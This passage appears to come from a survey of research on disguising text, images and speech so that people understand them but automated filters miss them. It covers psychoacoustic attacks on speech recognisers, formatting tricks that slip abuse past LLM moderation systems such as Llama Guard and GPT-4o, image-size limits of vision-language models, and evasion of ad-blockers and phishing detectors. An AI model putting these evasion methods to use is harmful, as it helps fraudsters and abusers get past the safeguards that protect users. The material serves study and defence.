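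A low machine success rate favours an evader who relies on people reading what filters miss. If a filter reads one disguised caption in ten, a fraudster who posts 20 of them can expect 18 to get through. The filter has to read most of them to stop the campaign, unless the service bans the account after the first detection or searches for pictures similar to the one it caught. Early, limited success at reading a kind of disguised text could therefore make that text useless for CAPTCHAs while hardly hindering a fraudster who uses it.

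Making CAPTCHAs harder for machines also made some of them harder for people. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues list a 2025 CAPTCHA based on visual illusions that people passed 87% of the time. A website can give anyone who fails another puzzle, but a spam recipient gets only one picture and has no reason to try again.

Anyone can use a published font to generate thousands of examples with known answers, then train a model or test a program on them. This helps defenders just as it helped people attack published CAPTCHAs. Someone who invents a new disguise for each message avoids this problem, but has to check each time that people can still read the message.

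Models have improved rapidly but still miss hidden images that people can read. GPT-4o missed most of the hateful illusions, and models released over the next two years did no better on the large DecoyBench images, although the two tests used different pictures. The weakness may be fundamental to how such models process images. *Time Blindness* argues this about video, attributing the failure to designs that analyse the shapes in each frame before connecting the frames.

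It could also mean that nobody has had much reason to fix it. Many people profited from breaking CAPTCHAs, whereas hidden text has so far been mostly a curiosity for model developers. Blurring or shrinking an image lets models read much of what they otherwise miss, and *When MLLMs miss what humans read* (2026) reports that training on text that people read by squinting changes how a model represents the hidden letters. Lu himself expects models built for video to read Ghost Font directly soon. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues say that their test measures a gap in current agents and that they don't claim machines will never close it.

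The best evidence for a lasting gap between people and machines is for the cut Chinese characters, where no simple change to the image is known to help models read them. But it comes from one study of models from 2025 or earlier. Capable models that can write code, crop an image and look again might already do better.

How long a disguised image has to keep fooling filters depends on who is using it. A fraudster may need it to work for only a few days, until enough victims have paid. A dissident who posts a disguised message also has to worry about future filters, because a censor can save the image and read it once better models are available.

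## Speech that people understand and machines mishear

The fraudster with the investor picture also sends the promise as a voice message. To get it past a word filter, the fraudster needs a recording that customers understand but a speech recogniser mishears. Human hearing has limits too, though listeners have no equivalent of squinting at a hybrid image or stepping back from it. Engineers use these limits to shrink music files by discarding sound that hardly anyone would notice.

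### What a loud sound hides

The hearing threshold is the lowest level at which people can detect a sound. In a silent room, this threshold depends on the sound's frequency. People with normal hearing are most sensitive to tones of a few thousand hertz (cycles per second) and much less sensitive to very deep or very high ones.

Other sounds raise the threshold. In frequency masking, a loud sound hides quieter ones close to its own frequency, especially slightly higher ones. For example, people can easily hear a 1.1 kHz (1,100 hertz) tone at 30 dB in a quiet room, but not while a steady 1 kHz tone plays at 60 dB, roughly the level of conversation. They can still hear a 5 kHz tone at 30 dB. In temporal masking, a loud sound hides quieter ones that come very shortly before it or up to about a fifth of a second after it.

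The masking threshold of speech changes as the speech does. In *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019) calculated it from frequency masking alone. They cut a recording into overlapping segments of about an eighth of a second and measured the power at 1,025 frequencies in each segment. Every strong peak raises the threshold at nearby frequencies, and they added these effects to the hearing threshold in quiet to get the masking threshold.

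Let D(t, k) be the level of an added sound at time t and frequency k, and θ(t, k) the masking threshold there. People should not hear the addition if

D(t, k) ≤ θ(t, k) for every t and k

The masking threshold sets a separate perceptual limit on the added sound for each moment and frequency, which makes more than 300,000 limits for a ten-second recording. It allows a fairly strong addition beneath a loud vowel and almost nothing in a pause, whereas an L∞ limit of 8/255 allows the same maximum change everywhere in a picture.

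### Sounds hidden beneath speech

In 2018, Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues used such a budget to attack Kaldi, an open-source speech recogniser whose internals they knew. Their paper, *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, takes its hearing thresholds from MP3 compression. The attack made Kaldi transcribe a sentence the researchers chose, while people heard the original. In one example, Kaldi transcribed a sentence about the cost of a Disney project as "I am a space invader coming for you." In sets of 100 randomly chosen pairs of recordings and target sentences, the attack failed on two to nine pairs, depending on the type of recording and how strictly the changes had to respect the thresholds.

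Twenty-two people then transcribed original and altered recordings through headphones in a soundproofed room. The researchers scored them by word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + extra words) ÷ words in the correct text

The word error rate can exceed 100% if a transcript has many extra words. Listeners had error rates of 12.59% on the originals and 12.61% on the altered versions, and none of them picked up the hidden sentences. Both rates are fairly high because the original sentences came from difficult newspaper articles and none of the listeners was a native English speaker.

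In a separate test, 30 people rated the quality of altered recordings against the originals. Recordings sounded better when the thresholds were used to limit the changes than when they were not, but the originals usually scored higher still. People could often hear a difference that did not affect their understanding of the words.

Qin and colleagues attacked a recogniser built entirely from neural networks, again with full knowledge of it, and succeeded with all 1,000 recordings they tried. They divided 80 online listeners among three tests, which compared the attack's masked changes with changes made by an older method that limited only their size.

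| Test | Unaltered recordings | Older method | Masked changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listeners heard noise in a single recording | 19% | 66% | 23% |
| Listeners picked the original from a pair | 50% expected from guessing | 82% | 66% |
| Listeners called a pair identical | 85% | 24% | 76% |

People who could compare a recording with masked changes to the unaltered version did better than chance at telling them apart. But recordings with masked changes sounded almost as clean as unaltered ones when heard alone, which is how a customer would hear them.

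These recordings fooled the recogniser only when it received them as files, and none worked when the researchers simulated playing them in a room. Recordings designed to withstand room echoes as well worked about half the time, but listeners heard noise in 83% of them, compared with 6% of unaltered recordings in the same test. An attacker who plays a command near someone's phone faces this trade-off. A fraudster who uploads a voice message mostly avoids it, although the service may compress the file.

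When Schönherr and colleagues compressed some of their recordings as MP3s, the hidden sentences were destroyed, but Kaldi still did not recover the original ones. They suspected that training a recogniser on compressed speech would push attackers into making audible changes. Dompteur, a later recogniser, uses a similar idea and discards sound that people can't hear. For the fraudster, a garbled transcript is as good as a chosen one if it contains no forbidden words. The fraudster's bigger problem is not knowing how the service's recogniser works, since both studies relied on that knowledge.

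### Removing what listeners do not need

Attackers can also mislead a recogniser by removing sound. In *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"*, Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues (2019) hypothesised that recognisers depend on parts of the speech signal that people don't need. They split recordings into components, such as individual frequencies, removed the weakest and put the rest back together. A recogniser then transcribed "no evil" as "Kenansville", the name of a town in Florida.

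This method removes faint sounds and relies on listeners not noticing, whereas masking hides an added sound from them. Natural recordings almost never have completely empty frequencies, so recognisers have not been trained on speech that does.

The researchers had in mind a dissident whose government searches automatic transcripts of phone calls for keywords. The dissident doesn't know which recogniser the government uses, has to disguise speech almost instantly and needs the disguise to survive the phone network. The method needs no knowledge of a recogniser's internals. In tests on common words, it made each of five recognisers fail at least 85% of the time with no more distortion than an ordinary 2G phone call. Recordings disguised against the hardest of the five to fool, which Google had trained on phone calls, had an estimated chance of at least 42% of fooling any of the others.

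The group tested whether people could follow the disguised speech by phoning online workers, playing them a conversation of about a minute with some parts altered, and asking them to write it down. The 61 people who completed the task averaged 98% accuracy on unaltered speech and 90% on altered speech.

Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues concluded that the alteration did not hinder understanding, because the difference was not statistically significant. If the alteration had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur about 2.4% of the time, and they had set a threshold of 1% in advance. The difference would be significant at the 5% threshold that many researchers use, so the survey gives some evidence that altered speech was slightly harder to follow. Callers could probably tolerate this, since they can ask each other to repeat a sentence.

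### A recogniser that adapts

An audio CAPTCHA plays a series of words, letters or digits for a visitor to type. Like an evader, its designer needs audio that people can understand and speech recognisers cannot. In *Attacks as Defenses*, Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues (2022) searched 20 published attacks on speech recognition for one that could produce such audio.

They tested three of the attacks in detail. Two of these optimise a recording against one known recogniser. Other recognisers made only small mistakes on the results, such as writing "Juan too tree" for "one two three", which a program can easily correct. The third attack, the Kenansville method, made all three unfamiliar recognisers write something that sounded nothing like the original.

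The group then considered an opponent who knows about the method and could add a little random noise to the recording before transcribing it. The noise fills the empty frequencies and lets the recogniser work again, so the CAPTCHA's designer has to remove more of the speech to defeat it.

Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues assumed that people would not understand a recording more distorted than a 2G phone call. Within that limit, the Kenansville attack made Google's recogniser fail on more than 90% of recordings without added noise, but on only about half with it. Two of the three other commercial recognisers showed the same pattern.

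The researchers acknowledged that calculated distortion is a poor measure of what people understand, so they asked 201 online workers to transcribe phrases of three or four words. The workers heard Google's own audio CAPTCHA and phrases altered with Kenansville strongly enough to defeat the noise trick. They made an average of 1.50 word errors on Google's phrases and 3.09 on the altered ones, where they missed nearly everything. More than 55% left the Kenansville phrase blank.

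This is the clearest case of the perceptual limit stopping an attacker. With weaker alterations, people understood the speech, but a recogniser could transcribe much of it after someone added noise. With stronger ones, Google's recogniser still failed, but most people could not understand the speech either. The designer could not meet both of the evader's conditions at once. The dissident has the same problem if the government adds noise to intercepted calls before transcribing them.

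However, the researchers counted a recording as a success only if the recogniser produced no text for any of 230 noisy versions of it. The fraudster needs only a transcript without the forbidden words, which might take less distortion.

The limit also turned out to be specific to one method of altering speech. The group designed a new method that removes the weakest frequencies and flattens the strongest. People recognise vowels largely from where the strongest frequencies lie, so they can still follow the flattened version. The workers made 1.21 errors per phrase on these recordings, significantly fewer than on Google's CAPTCHA, and left none blank. Google's recogniser transcribed none of the test phrases correctly.

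A recogniser that the researchers trained on such recordings did better, identifying up to 51% of individual words, letters and digits. At that rate it would solve a six-item CAPTCHA about 1.8% of the time (0.51⁶), which is above the 1% at which the researchers consider a CAPTCHA broken. Stronger distortion brought the success rate down to about 0.5%. A filter can miss more words than a CAPTCHA solver can, and half the words in a voice message promising to double any deposit might well be enough for it to recognise the scam.

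### Exceeding the masking threshold

Makarov, Schönherr and Gerkmann (2025), in *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?*, show how much an attacker gains by letting added noise rise above the masking threshold. They studied software that removes background noise from speech, for example in hearing aids and phone calls. A service might also clean up recordings this way before transcribing them. With full knowledge of the software, they added noise to recordings so that the cleaned version would contain a different sentence.

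They let the noise exceed the threshold by a tolerance of 0 to 40 dB, while capping its total energy. A tolerance of 10 dB allows ten times the threshold power at each moment and frequency, and 20 dB allows a hundred times. The table gives word error rates against the attacker's sentence, so a low rate means the attack worked. It also shows Schönherr and colleagues' results for Kaldi, obtained without a cap on total energy.

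| Tolerance | Kaldi, 2018 | Direct enhancement, 2025 | Diffusion enhancement, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 dB | 11% | 20% | 71% |
| 20 dB | 36% | 20% | 80% |
| 10 dB | 93% | 49% | 115% |
| 0 dB | 138% | 137% | not reported |

At the strict threshold, the attacks on Kaldi and on direct enhancement usually failed to produce the chosen sentence. At 20 dB, the attack on direct enhancement produced most of the chosen words, and another 20 dB did not improve it. Diffusion models, which build up clean speech in many partly random steps, were much harder to attack. Even with no limits on the noise, the attack on the diffusion model had an error rate of 47%, which fell to 27% when the researchers fixed the random choices in advance.

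A failure in this table doesn't mean the machine transcribed the original correctly. At 0 dB it may have produced nonsense, which would suit the fraudster. Makarov and colleagues measured how noticeable the noise was only with software, whose scores changed little with the tolerance. Their results show that an attack targeting a chosen sentence needs louder noise than strict masking allows, but not when a listener would start to notice it.

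### Unpleasant speech that people can follow

Many recent systems use a speech tokenizer, which turns sound into small units for a language model to process. *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* (Zhang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) introduces T-SemAttack, which adds noise designed to disrupt these units. The method discourages noise above the masking threshold but doesn't forbid it.

They tested the noise on seven recognisers that they had not used to design it, including commercial systems from OpenAI, iFlytek and ByteDance. On recordings of several English speakers, it raised word error rates from between 1% and 6% to between 30% and 104%. Ordinary random noise, at a somewhat higher level, produced error rates of only 2% to 11%. The effect was less consistent in Chinese, where ByteDance's recogniser had an error rate of only 6.3% with the noise added.

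Twenty people compared altered recordings with the originals. They rated the sound quality, how well the words matched and how similar the voice was, each from 0 to 5. The table includes two earlier methods and the average word error rate of the seven recognisers on English speech.

| Method | Sound quality | Words | Voice | Recognisers' error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2E-VGuard | 2.67 | 4.29 | 3.98 | 21% |
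| AudioShield | 2.63 | 3.32 | 1.66 | 53% |
| T-SemAttack | 3.01 | 4.32 | 3.87 | 60% |

E2E-VGuard and AudioShield sounded about equally bad, but listeners found the words much clearer with E2E-VGuard. T-SemAttack's noise was clearly audible, and Zhang, Mi and colleagues compare hearing it to listening in a café or on a street. They aim to keep recordings usable, not to make the change inaudible.

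The ratings probably overstate how easy the speech was to understand, because the listeners had both the original recording and its text. They also heard only four sentences in each version.

T-SemAttack's noise survived several standard clean-up programs. The most effective defence, a diffusion model that tries to restore clean speech, reduced one recogniser's error rate from 104% to 22%. The researchers also trained a more robust tokenizer on noisy speech and then on examples of their own attack. In a test of spoken commands, a system using it scored 77.9 on attacked recordings, compared with 35.0 for the best existing tokenizer. They did not report redesigning the attack to defeat either defence, so an attacker who did might get better results. The CAPTCHA study suggests that the stronger attack might also make the speech harder for people to understand.

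### Testing commercial moderation

Most people who disguise speech on social networks do it without calculating masking thresholds. *Metamorphic Testing for Audio Content Moderation Software* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lists 14 kinds of alteration, drawn from 2,000 clips collected from YouTube, WeChat, Bilibili and TikTok to see how users try to get harmful speech past moderation. Most change the sound, for example by altering its speed, pitch or volume or by adding noise or echo. One substitutes similar-sounding words, and another inserts pauses and repetitions.

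Metamorphic testing checks software by changing an input in a way that shouldn't change the answer. For example, a moderation product that flags a spoken insult should still flag it when an echo is added. The researchers altered abusive, pornographic and spam messages, most of which they had produced from written text with a speech synthesiser.

To check that the meaning survived, three people rated a random sample of 2,000 pairs of altered and original clips, hearing each clip without its counterpart. On a scale from 1 to 5, the altered clips averaged 4.91 for still being harmful and 4.29 for being recognisable. These ratings are good evidence that people could tell what kind of message they were hearing, which can take only a few words if the message is an insult. But the raters did not transcribe the clips, so the ratings don't show whether a customer would catch every digit of a phone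 number, as they would need to in order to call it.

Five commercial products failed to flag the following average shares of the altered clips:

| Product | Language | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| NextData | Chinese | 16.7% |
| AssemblyAI | English | 18.3% |
| Baidu | Chinese | 35.1% |
| Gladia | English | 38.6% |
| Tencent | Chinese | 51.1% |

Success rates varied widely between alterations, which the averages don't show. Some alterations never got past certain products, while the most effective got past one product 84.8% of the time. The products also differ in language and in the types of message the researchers tested, so the table is not a fair ranking.

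Some evaders wouldn't need to disguise their messages. The researchers altered only messages that the software flagged in their original form, and for Tencent these seem to have included just 33 of 100 spam messages.

Wang and colleagues then retrained an open moderation model on a sample of the altered clips. The retrained model missed almost none of the altered clips in their test set, but it was slightly less accurate on harmless speech. The test set contained the same kinds of alteration as the training set, so the result shows that a service can quickly learn to detect alterations it has already collected, but not how the model would handle a new kind.

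### Keeping the words and hiding the speaker

Voice anonymisation must keep a speaker's words intelligible while hiding who said them. A whistleblower, for example, might want a journalist to publish a recording without revealing the source. Accurate machine transcription may even be welcome, since it can provide subtitles.

Governments can also use voice identification to find out who is speaking, so the dissident on the phone wants to defeat that as well as speech recognition. Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues tested Kenansville on a Microsoft service that they had trained to recognise 20 speakers. Altering a single speech sound in a sentence was often enough to make the service identify the wrong person. Their listener survey covered only the words, not the speaker's identity. But a change that people hardly notice is unlikely to stop a friend or an investigator from recognising the caller.

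Zhang, Mi and colleagues gave three voice-cloning systems recordings altered with T-SemAttack and measured how closely the cloned voices matched the real speakers. The average similarity score fell from 0.74 to 0.28, yet listeners rated the altered recordings themselves 3.87 out of 5 for voice similarity. The alteration protected speakers from voice cloning while leaving them recognisable to people. It would be a poor choice for a speaker who wants automatic subtitles, because speech recognisers misheard so many of the words. With SceneGuard's background noise, a recogniser still got nearly all the words right.

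AudioShield came closer to hiding the speaker's identity from human listeners, with a voice-similarity rating of 1.66, but its words were also rated the least clear. One method isn't enough to show that disguising a voice from people always makes the words less clear. A whistleblower can have someone else read the words aloud, which the dissident on a live call can't do.

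## The argument that a human-like filter cannot be evaded

In the audio CAPTCHA experiments, distorting speech enough to defeat Google's recogniser also left most listeners unable to follow it, until the researchers changed their method. If every disguise had this effect, nobody could get a message past a good enough filter. The argument for such a filter runs as follows:

1. The audience must be able to perceive the payload.
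2. The filter receives what the audience receives.
3. A machine can recognise whatever people recognise.
4. Therefore, anyone who evades the filter also loses the audience.

Let M(x) be the message that the filter extracts from an input x, and let H(x) be the message that people take from it. Suppose the filter blocks x whenever M(x) is the payload p. If M(x) = H(x) for every x, the filter blocks every input with H(x) = p, so no input meets both of the evader's conditions.

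The conclusion follows from the premises, so critics have to show that a premise is false. One exception may be enough, because an evader who finds an input that people and the filter read differently can often reuse it.

### Advertisements that people must be able to recognise

Storey, Reisman and colleagues make the argument most clearly in *The Future of Ad Blocking* (2017). Ad-blockers at the time used long lists of rules, maintained by volunteers, to recognise advertisements by their web addresses or by the code of the page. A publisher could defeat a rule by moving an advertisement to a new address, which no reader would notice. In August 2016, Facebook made the code of its advertisements so similar to that of ordinary posts that Adblock Plus, a popular blocker, could no longer tell them apart.

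Storey and colleagues proposed a "perceptual" ad-blocker that ignores web addresses and code and uses only what a reader can see. US regulators require advertisements to be clearly recognisable as such, and the European Union has similar rules. Facebook therefore labels its advertisements "Sponsored", and many other companies use the small AdChoices icon. Storey and colleagues claimed that their blocker would find 100% of the advertisements covered by such a standard, as long as the label was unambiguous and advertisers used it. Publishers could not evade it by changing an address, and would have to get a new standard approved or break the law by hiding the label from readers.

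The group's prototype looked for boxes about the size of a Facebook post, then for the word "Sponsored" and a link to Facebook's page about advertising. The group released it in April 2017 as a browser extension that highlighted advertisements instead of blocking them. It soon had about 30,000 users and was still working when they wrote the paper.

The 100% figure applies only to labelled advertisements. Of 183 advertisements the group collected from leading news sites, a little over 60% carried the AdChoices icon, so a perfect icon detector would have missed more than a third of them.

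Storey and colleagues also expected publishers to try distorting the labels, as CAPTCHAs distort letters. They thought OCR and approximate image matching would help against this, and that distortion would have drawbacks for publishers. A publisher who doesn't know which readers use a blocker has to show the distorted label to everyone, and blind readers' software can't read a word drawn as a noisy picture. The researchers acknowledged that nobody had yet tested perceptual blocking against real attempts to evade it.

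### Does the audience have to notice?

Advertisers want people to notice the product, but the law requires a noticeable label on the advertisement. According to Storey and colleagues, large minorities of consumers cannot accurately identify online advertisements, and most don't know the AdChoices icon. Tramèr and colleagues cite research in which fewer than 27% of users understood the icon. An advertiser who made the label harder to recognise would therefore lose few customers, and might gain some who mistook the advertisement for an article.

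So in this case the regulator, more than the audience, stops the evader from hiding what the filter looks for. Storey and colleagues recommend better enforcement of the laws on misleading advertising, partly because it would make ad-blockers more robust. They also point out that a program can look for the icon whether or not consumers know it. That works for a standard label, but not for a fraudster's promise to double a deposit, which has no standard form.

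Evaders can also tell their audience how to look. Someone who hides a slogan in the broad shapes of a street scene can ask followers to squint, perhaps in a message on another service. Most other viewers would see only the street, and a filter that perceived only what they did would miss the slogan. To stop this evader, the filter has to recognise what the best-informed members of the audience can. That may take background knowledge as well as accurate perception, as with the Chinese advertisements that called the chat service QQ "penguin".

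Yang and colleagues also point out that an attacker can use stronger disguises if they accept that some people will miss the message. If a fraudster reaches a million people with a caption that only one in five can read, 200,000 people still read it, but a filter that performed like a typical viewer would miss it.

### When the filter receives something else

The prototype that Storey and colleagues built did not always receive what readers saw. It examined the image files listed in a page's code, but a browser may crop, combine or move these files before displaying them. Tramèr and colleagues found AdChoices icons on CNN's website that shared a file with other logos. Readers saw only the icon, but the prototype received the whole file and failed to recognise the icon in it. Facebook put hidden "Sponsored" labels in ordinary posts so that blockers relying on the code would remove posts people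 wanted to read. A blocker has to analyse the page as displayed to avoid these problems, and Adblock Plus started a project to find advertisements in screenshots.

Text moderation has the same problem on a larger scale. In a June 2026 study, Yang and colleagues scattered the words of short abusive messages through harmless reviews and used formatting to make those words stand out. The formatting draws a reader's eye to the marked words, but a moderation system that receives only plain text gets a long, mostly friendly review with a few odd words in it.

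The group recruited 370 people. In the first round, 120 compared pairs of layouts and chose the one in which the abuse was easier to recognise, which reduced 108 layouts to 21. In the second round, 250 people looked at samples on their phones and typed out any abuse they found. The researchers checked these answers by hand, because some participants who claimed to recognise a whole message had typed only a word or two of it. After this, recognition averaged 80% across the 21 layouts and ranged from 72% to 92%.

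The table shows how often five moderation systems flagged plain messages and messages in the most recognisable layout, when the attacker had only one attempt. Each range covers five categories of abuse.

| System | Plain messages | Disguised messages |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 75–98% | 0% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 78–97% | 0–3% |
| GPT-4o | 89–100% | 2–4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 92–100% | 7–12% |
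| Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety | 61–89% | 12–17% |

The main result, over 86% human recognition and under 1% detection, assumes that the attacker can try up to three layouts and see whether the system flags each one. A service that suspends accounts after a failed attempt would do better. The human recognition figure is also indirect, because it comes from the layouts' scores in the user study, not from people reading the messages that got through.

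Participants knew that they were looking for abuse, so they might have reported it even where there was none. To check, Yang and colleagues ran two further surveys in which every text was harmless. In one, 122 people wrongly reported abuse in 2.74% of their judgements. In the other, which showed texts in pairs, 125 people did so in 3.40%. With so few false reports, guessing is very unlikely to explain the high recognition rates. The results don't show how many people would notice the messages while scrolling through a feed, and the researchers say that their findings apply to informed, attentive readers.

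Even without formatting, scattering the abusive words through a harmless review got about 70% of messages past Google's Perspective API, a widely used toxicity detector. Adding formatting raised this to 99%. If the detector had ignored the formatting, the two figures would have been about equal, so the characters or codes that produce it may have caused some of the errors.

Yang and colleagues tried two defences. Changing the score at which a system flags a text helped little and made the system less accurate on ordinary texts. Four older classifiers from the BERT family of language models did better than most of the large systems, but caught only 15% to 20% of the disguised messages on the first attempt and 12% to 16% when the attacker had three attempts. They also argue that removing formatting before display would not be enough, since capital letters alone can guide readers to the message.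 They think training a filter on disguised examples could work if its designers build in the rules behind the disguises.

Some of the tested systems belong to model families that can analyse pictures, but in this study they received only text. The information was lost before it reached the filter, so the results count against the second premise, not the third.

### Small details in large pictures

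A filter may receive less detail from a picture than viewers can see. *Know When to Zoom* (Vohra and Xu, 2026) tested seven vision-language models from four companies. The services that run these models limit the size of the images they process. Recent Claude models shrink a picture until its longer side is at most 2,576 pixels, and further if necessary. A car 20 pixels wide in a drone photograph 8,000 pixels wide therefore reaches the model about 6 pixels wide.

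Other services have different rules. By default, the two OpenAI models in the study kept pictures at full size but rejected any that needed more than 30,000 patches of 32 by 32 pixels. A photograph of 7,680 by 4,320 pixels needs

(7,680 ÷ 32) × (4,320 ÷ 32) = 240 × 135 = 32,400 patches

so the service returned an error message. A filter built on such a model needs a rule for what to do next. If it passes every picture it can't process, an evader only has to upload a very large one, and if it blocks them all, it also blocks harmless photographs.

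Vohra and Xu tested how well the models could read small text after images were shrunk. Each image showed a random five-character code on a plain background, with a red ring around it so that the model did not have to search. They recorded the height of capital letters at which a model read half the codes perfectly. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, this was 4.2 pixels on an image 1,024 pixels wide and 12.0 pixels on one 8,000 pixels wide. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, it rose from 4.2 to 13.2 pixels. The researchers predict that, at default settings, models that accept a photograph of 7,680 by 4,320 pixels would need letters 10 to 13 pixels high.

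An evader might write a caption in smaller letters than that and rely on people to zoom in. But letters 10 pixels high are less than 1/400 of that photograph's height, so viewers would have to know where to look. Many services also shrink pictures before displaying them. If the filter receives the same reduced copy as the audience, the small caption disappears for both.

The filter can zoom in too. Vohra and Xu asked models 601 questions about small objects in real photographs. Cutting each photograph into up to nine overlapping tiles and sending them with an overview raised accuracy by 11.1 to 14.5 percentage points for the Claude and Gemini models. GPT-6.1 Sol's accuracy rose from 50.7% to 83.7% because the service no longer rejected the largest photographs. A moderation service using this method would have to pay to process up to ten images per upload. A cheaper method, in which the model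 first chose one region to enlarge, worked about as well for Claude and Gemini with roughly 40% of the image data. However, each question told the model what to look for, while a moderation filter has to search without being told whether a picture contains a small caption or where it is.

When an image had lost the detail needed to answer a question, Claude and Gemini each chose an option saying that the image did not show enough detail about half the time. Gemini gave a confident wrong answer to 43% to 48% of these questions, compared with 5% to 9% for Claude. A service could look more closely at an image whenever a model chooses that option, but a confident wrong answer would not trigger a closer look.

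These were ordinary pictures, not designed to deceive a model. Enlarging an image would not reveal every hidden message. Models could read the hybrid lettering in DecoyBench once the researchers shrank the image, so a filter may have to examine the same picture at several sizes.

### Average accuracy and accuracy against an opponent

A filter that receives exactly what people see must still recognise the payload however the evader presents it. Tramèr and colleagues tested this with seven visual detectors of advertisements or their labels. They first measured how many of these the detectors missed on ordinary news pages, then altered the content to evade detection.

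| Detector | What it looked for | Missed on ordinary pages | Successful evasions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual hash | AdChoices logo | 3 of 41 | 100% |
| Feature matching | AdChoices logo with text | 0 of 17 | 100% |
| OCR | The word "AdChoices" | 1 of 17 | 100% |
| Object detector | AdChoices logo in a frame | 5 of 29 | 100% |
| Image classifier | Advertisement in a frame | 21 of 39 | 100% |
| Percival | Large advertisement in a frame | 3 of 33 | 100% |
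| Object detector | Advertisements in a screenshot | 6 of 30 | 95–100% |

A detector's performance on ordinary pages did not predict how well it resisted evasion. Feature matching, which compares distinctive points such as corners, found all of the ordinary logos but none of the altered ones.

The two columns of results measure different things. For an input x, let A(x) be all the versions of x, including x itself, from which people would take the same message. Then

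average accuracy = the share of ordinary inputs x that the filter gets right

accuracy against an opponent = the share of ordinary inputs x for which the filter gets every version in A(x) right

The second figure can never be higher than the first, and may be far lower. Suppose a detector misreads only one in a million of the legible ways to draw the word "Sponsored". It would hardly ever make a mistake on ordinary pages. But an advertising network with its own copy of the detector could search for a version the detector misreads and put it on every advertisement.

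Storey and colleagues' claim of 100% accuracy may be reasonable for labels that companies draw in the usual way. But to conclude that nobody can evade the blocker, they would need the same accuracy on every version of a label that people can still recognise. Tramèr and colleagues searched only a small part of those versions, mostly ones with very slight changes, and still found failures nearly every time.

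An evader doesn't have to repeat the search for each page. In one experiment, Tramèr and colleagues made a single, nearly transparent pattern that a publisher could lay over any page. It hid every advertisement in their 20 test screenshots from the detector, although they had made it using screenshots of other websites.

They also attacked AdblockRadio, a program that turns down the volume of radio streams during advertisements. When they added noise with less than a five-thousandth of the sound's energy to the advertisements in the program's own demonstration podcast, the program no longer detected them. This result comes from one podcast, and the researchers called the noise nearly inaudible without testing it on listeners. They didn't test the pictures on people either, but inferred from the size of the changes that people would not notice them.

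OCR can fail on a slightly altered label even though programs can solve many text CAPTCHAs. Tramèr and colleagues explain that a CAPTCHA's designer doesn't have the solver's program and must find distortions that are hard for any program to read, whereas an ad-blocker's opponents have their own copy of the blocker. Unlike a CAPTCHA solver, the blocker must also avoid removing ordinary content by mistake, and it has to decide almost immediately. Retraining it takes much more work than producing a new attack.

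The researchers describe this as essentially the worst situation for a visual classifier. A social network is better placed because it keeps its filter on its own servers, where someone trying to post a scam can't examine how it works. The success rates of nearly 100% therefore don't apply to every filter.

Tramèr and colleagues wrote that machine learning might one day reach human-level perception, and that they did not want to discredit perceptual ad-blocking. But a model could read as many captions as people do on average and still misread different ones, and an evader would look for exactly those. The argument holds only if the model succeeds wherever people do, including on pictures designed to fool it. Models have become far better at reading ordinary pictures since that study, but their accuracy against an opponent has improved much less clearly. In the 2026 tests by Zhao, Li and colleagues,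 slightly altered pictures misled GPT-6 Astra 60% of the time.

### Phishing pages and the brands they copy

Phishing pages look like an ideal case for a human-like filter. The page has to resemble a real brand's website, or its victims won't type in their passwords, and a program can take a screenshot of what they see. The program can then work out which brand the page resembles and check whether the web address belongs to that brand. The address check is essential, because a filter that only judged appearances the way people do would miss the same imitations. With the check, a better imitation should be easier to catch.

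*Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tested seven such detectors on real phishing pages that security companies and others reported between July 2021 and July 2023. The full collection contained 451,514 pages imitating 270 brands. The table gives results for a varied sample of 4,190 of these pages and for 2,500 snapshots of legitimate websites.

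| Detector | What it compares | Phishing pages detected | Legitimate pages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhishZoo | Logos with screenshots | 76.1% | 93.9% |
| Involution | Logos | 60.6% | 4.0% |
| Phishpedia | Logos | 57.2% | 16.2% |
| PhishIntention | Logos | 49.1% | 0% |
| VisualPhishNet | Screenshots | 33.8% | 13.5% |
| EMD | Screenshots | 27.4% | 26.4% |
| DynaPhish | Logos | 22.0% | 0% |

PhishZoo appears to detect phishing best, but it flagged a larger share of legitimate pages than of phishing pages. It named the right brand for fewer than a tenth of the phishing pages it caught. The two detectors that flagged no legitimate pages missed at least half of the phishing pages.

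Many of these failures came largely from incomplete logo lists and missing log-in forms, rather than from poor visual recognition. The logo detectors compare what they find with a fixed list, and companies change their logos. When the researchers added more old and new logos to the list, Phishpedia's detection rate for brands on the list rose from 74.5% to 88.0%. Its rate on the full collection, which includes brands missing from the list, was 70.5%. PhishIntention also checks whether a page asks for log-in details, which helps it avoid false alarms, but about half of the sampled pages did not ask for any. A customer who knows a brand can recognise it on a page with a new logo or no log-in form, without needing an updated list.

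Ji and colleagues examined 6,000 detection failures by hand to learn what phishers do. Some phishers had left out the logo, so the detector had nothing to compare. Others had restyled it, for example by writing Facebook's name in capitals and a different typeface. The researchers then altered the logos of 110 brands. Both obvious and subtle changes considerably weakened the logo detectors. Detectors that compare whole screenshots were more stable, but they often failed to identify the brand and had caught relatively few phishing pages to begin with.

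A phisher who evades the detector still has to deceive the victim. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, tested this with 470 people, who each judged screenshots of 15 pages from 15 well-known brands. Half saw legitimate pages and ordinary phishing pages. The other half saw legitimate pages, four real phishing pages that had evaded a commercial detector, and four phishing pages that the researchers had altered to evade a detector.

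The researchers altered phishing pages in four ways, and pages with three of these alterations deceived people about as well as ordinary phishing pages did. Participants often overlooked even a new background image, but they were significantly more likely to notice added spelling mistakes. A phisher may therefore lose fewer victims by changing much of the screen than by misspelling a few words. The altered pages had evaded a detector that analyses a page's code and not its appearance, so these results don't show what a phisher would have to do to evade a visual detector.

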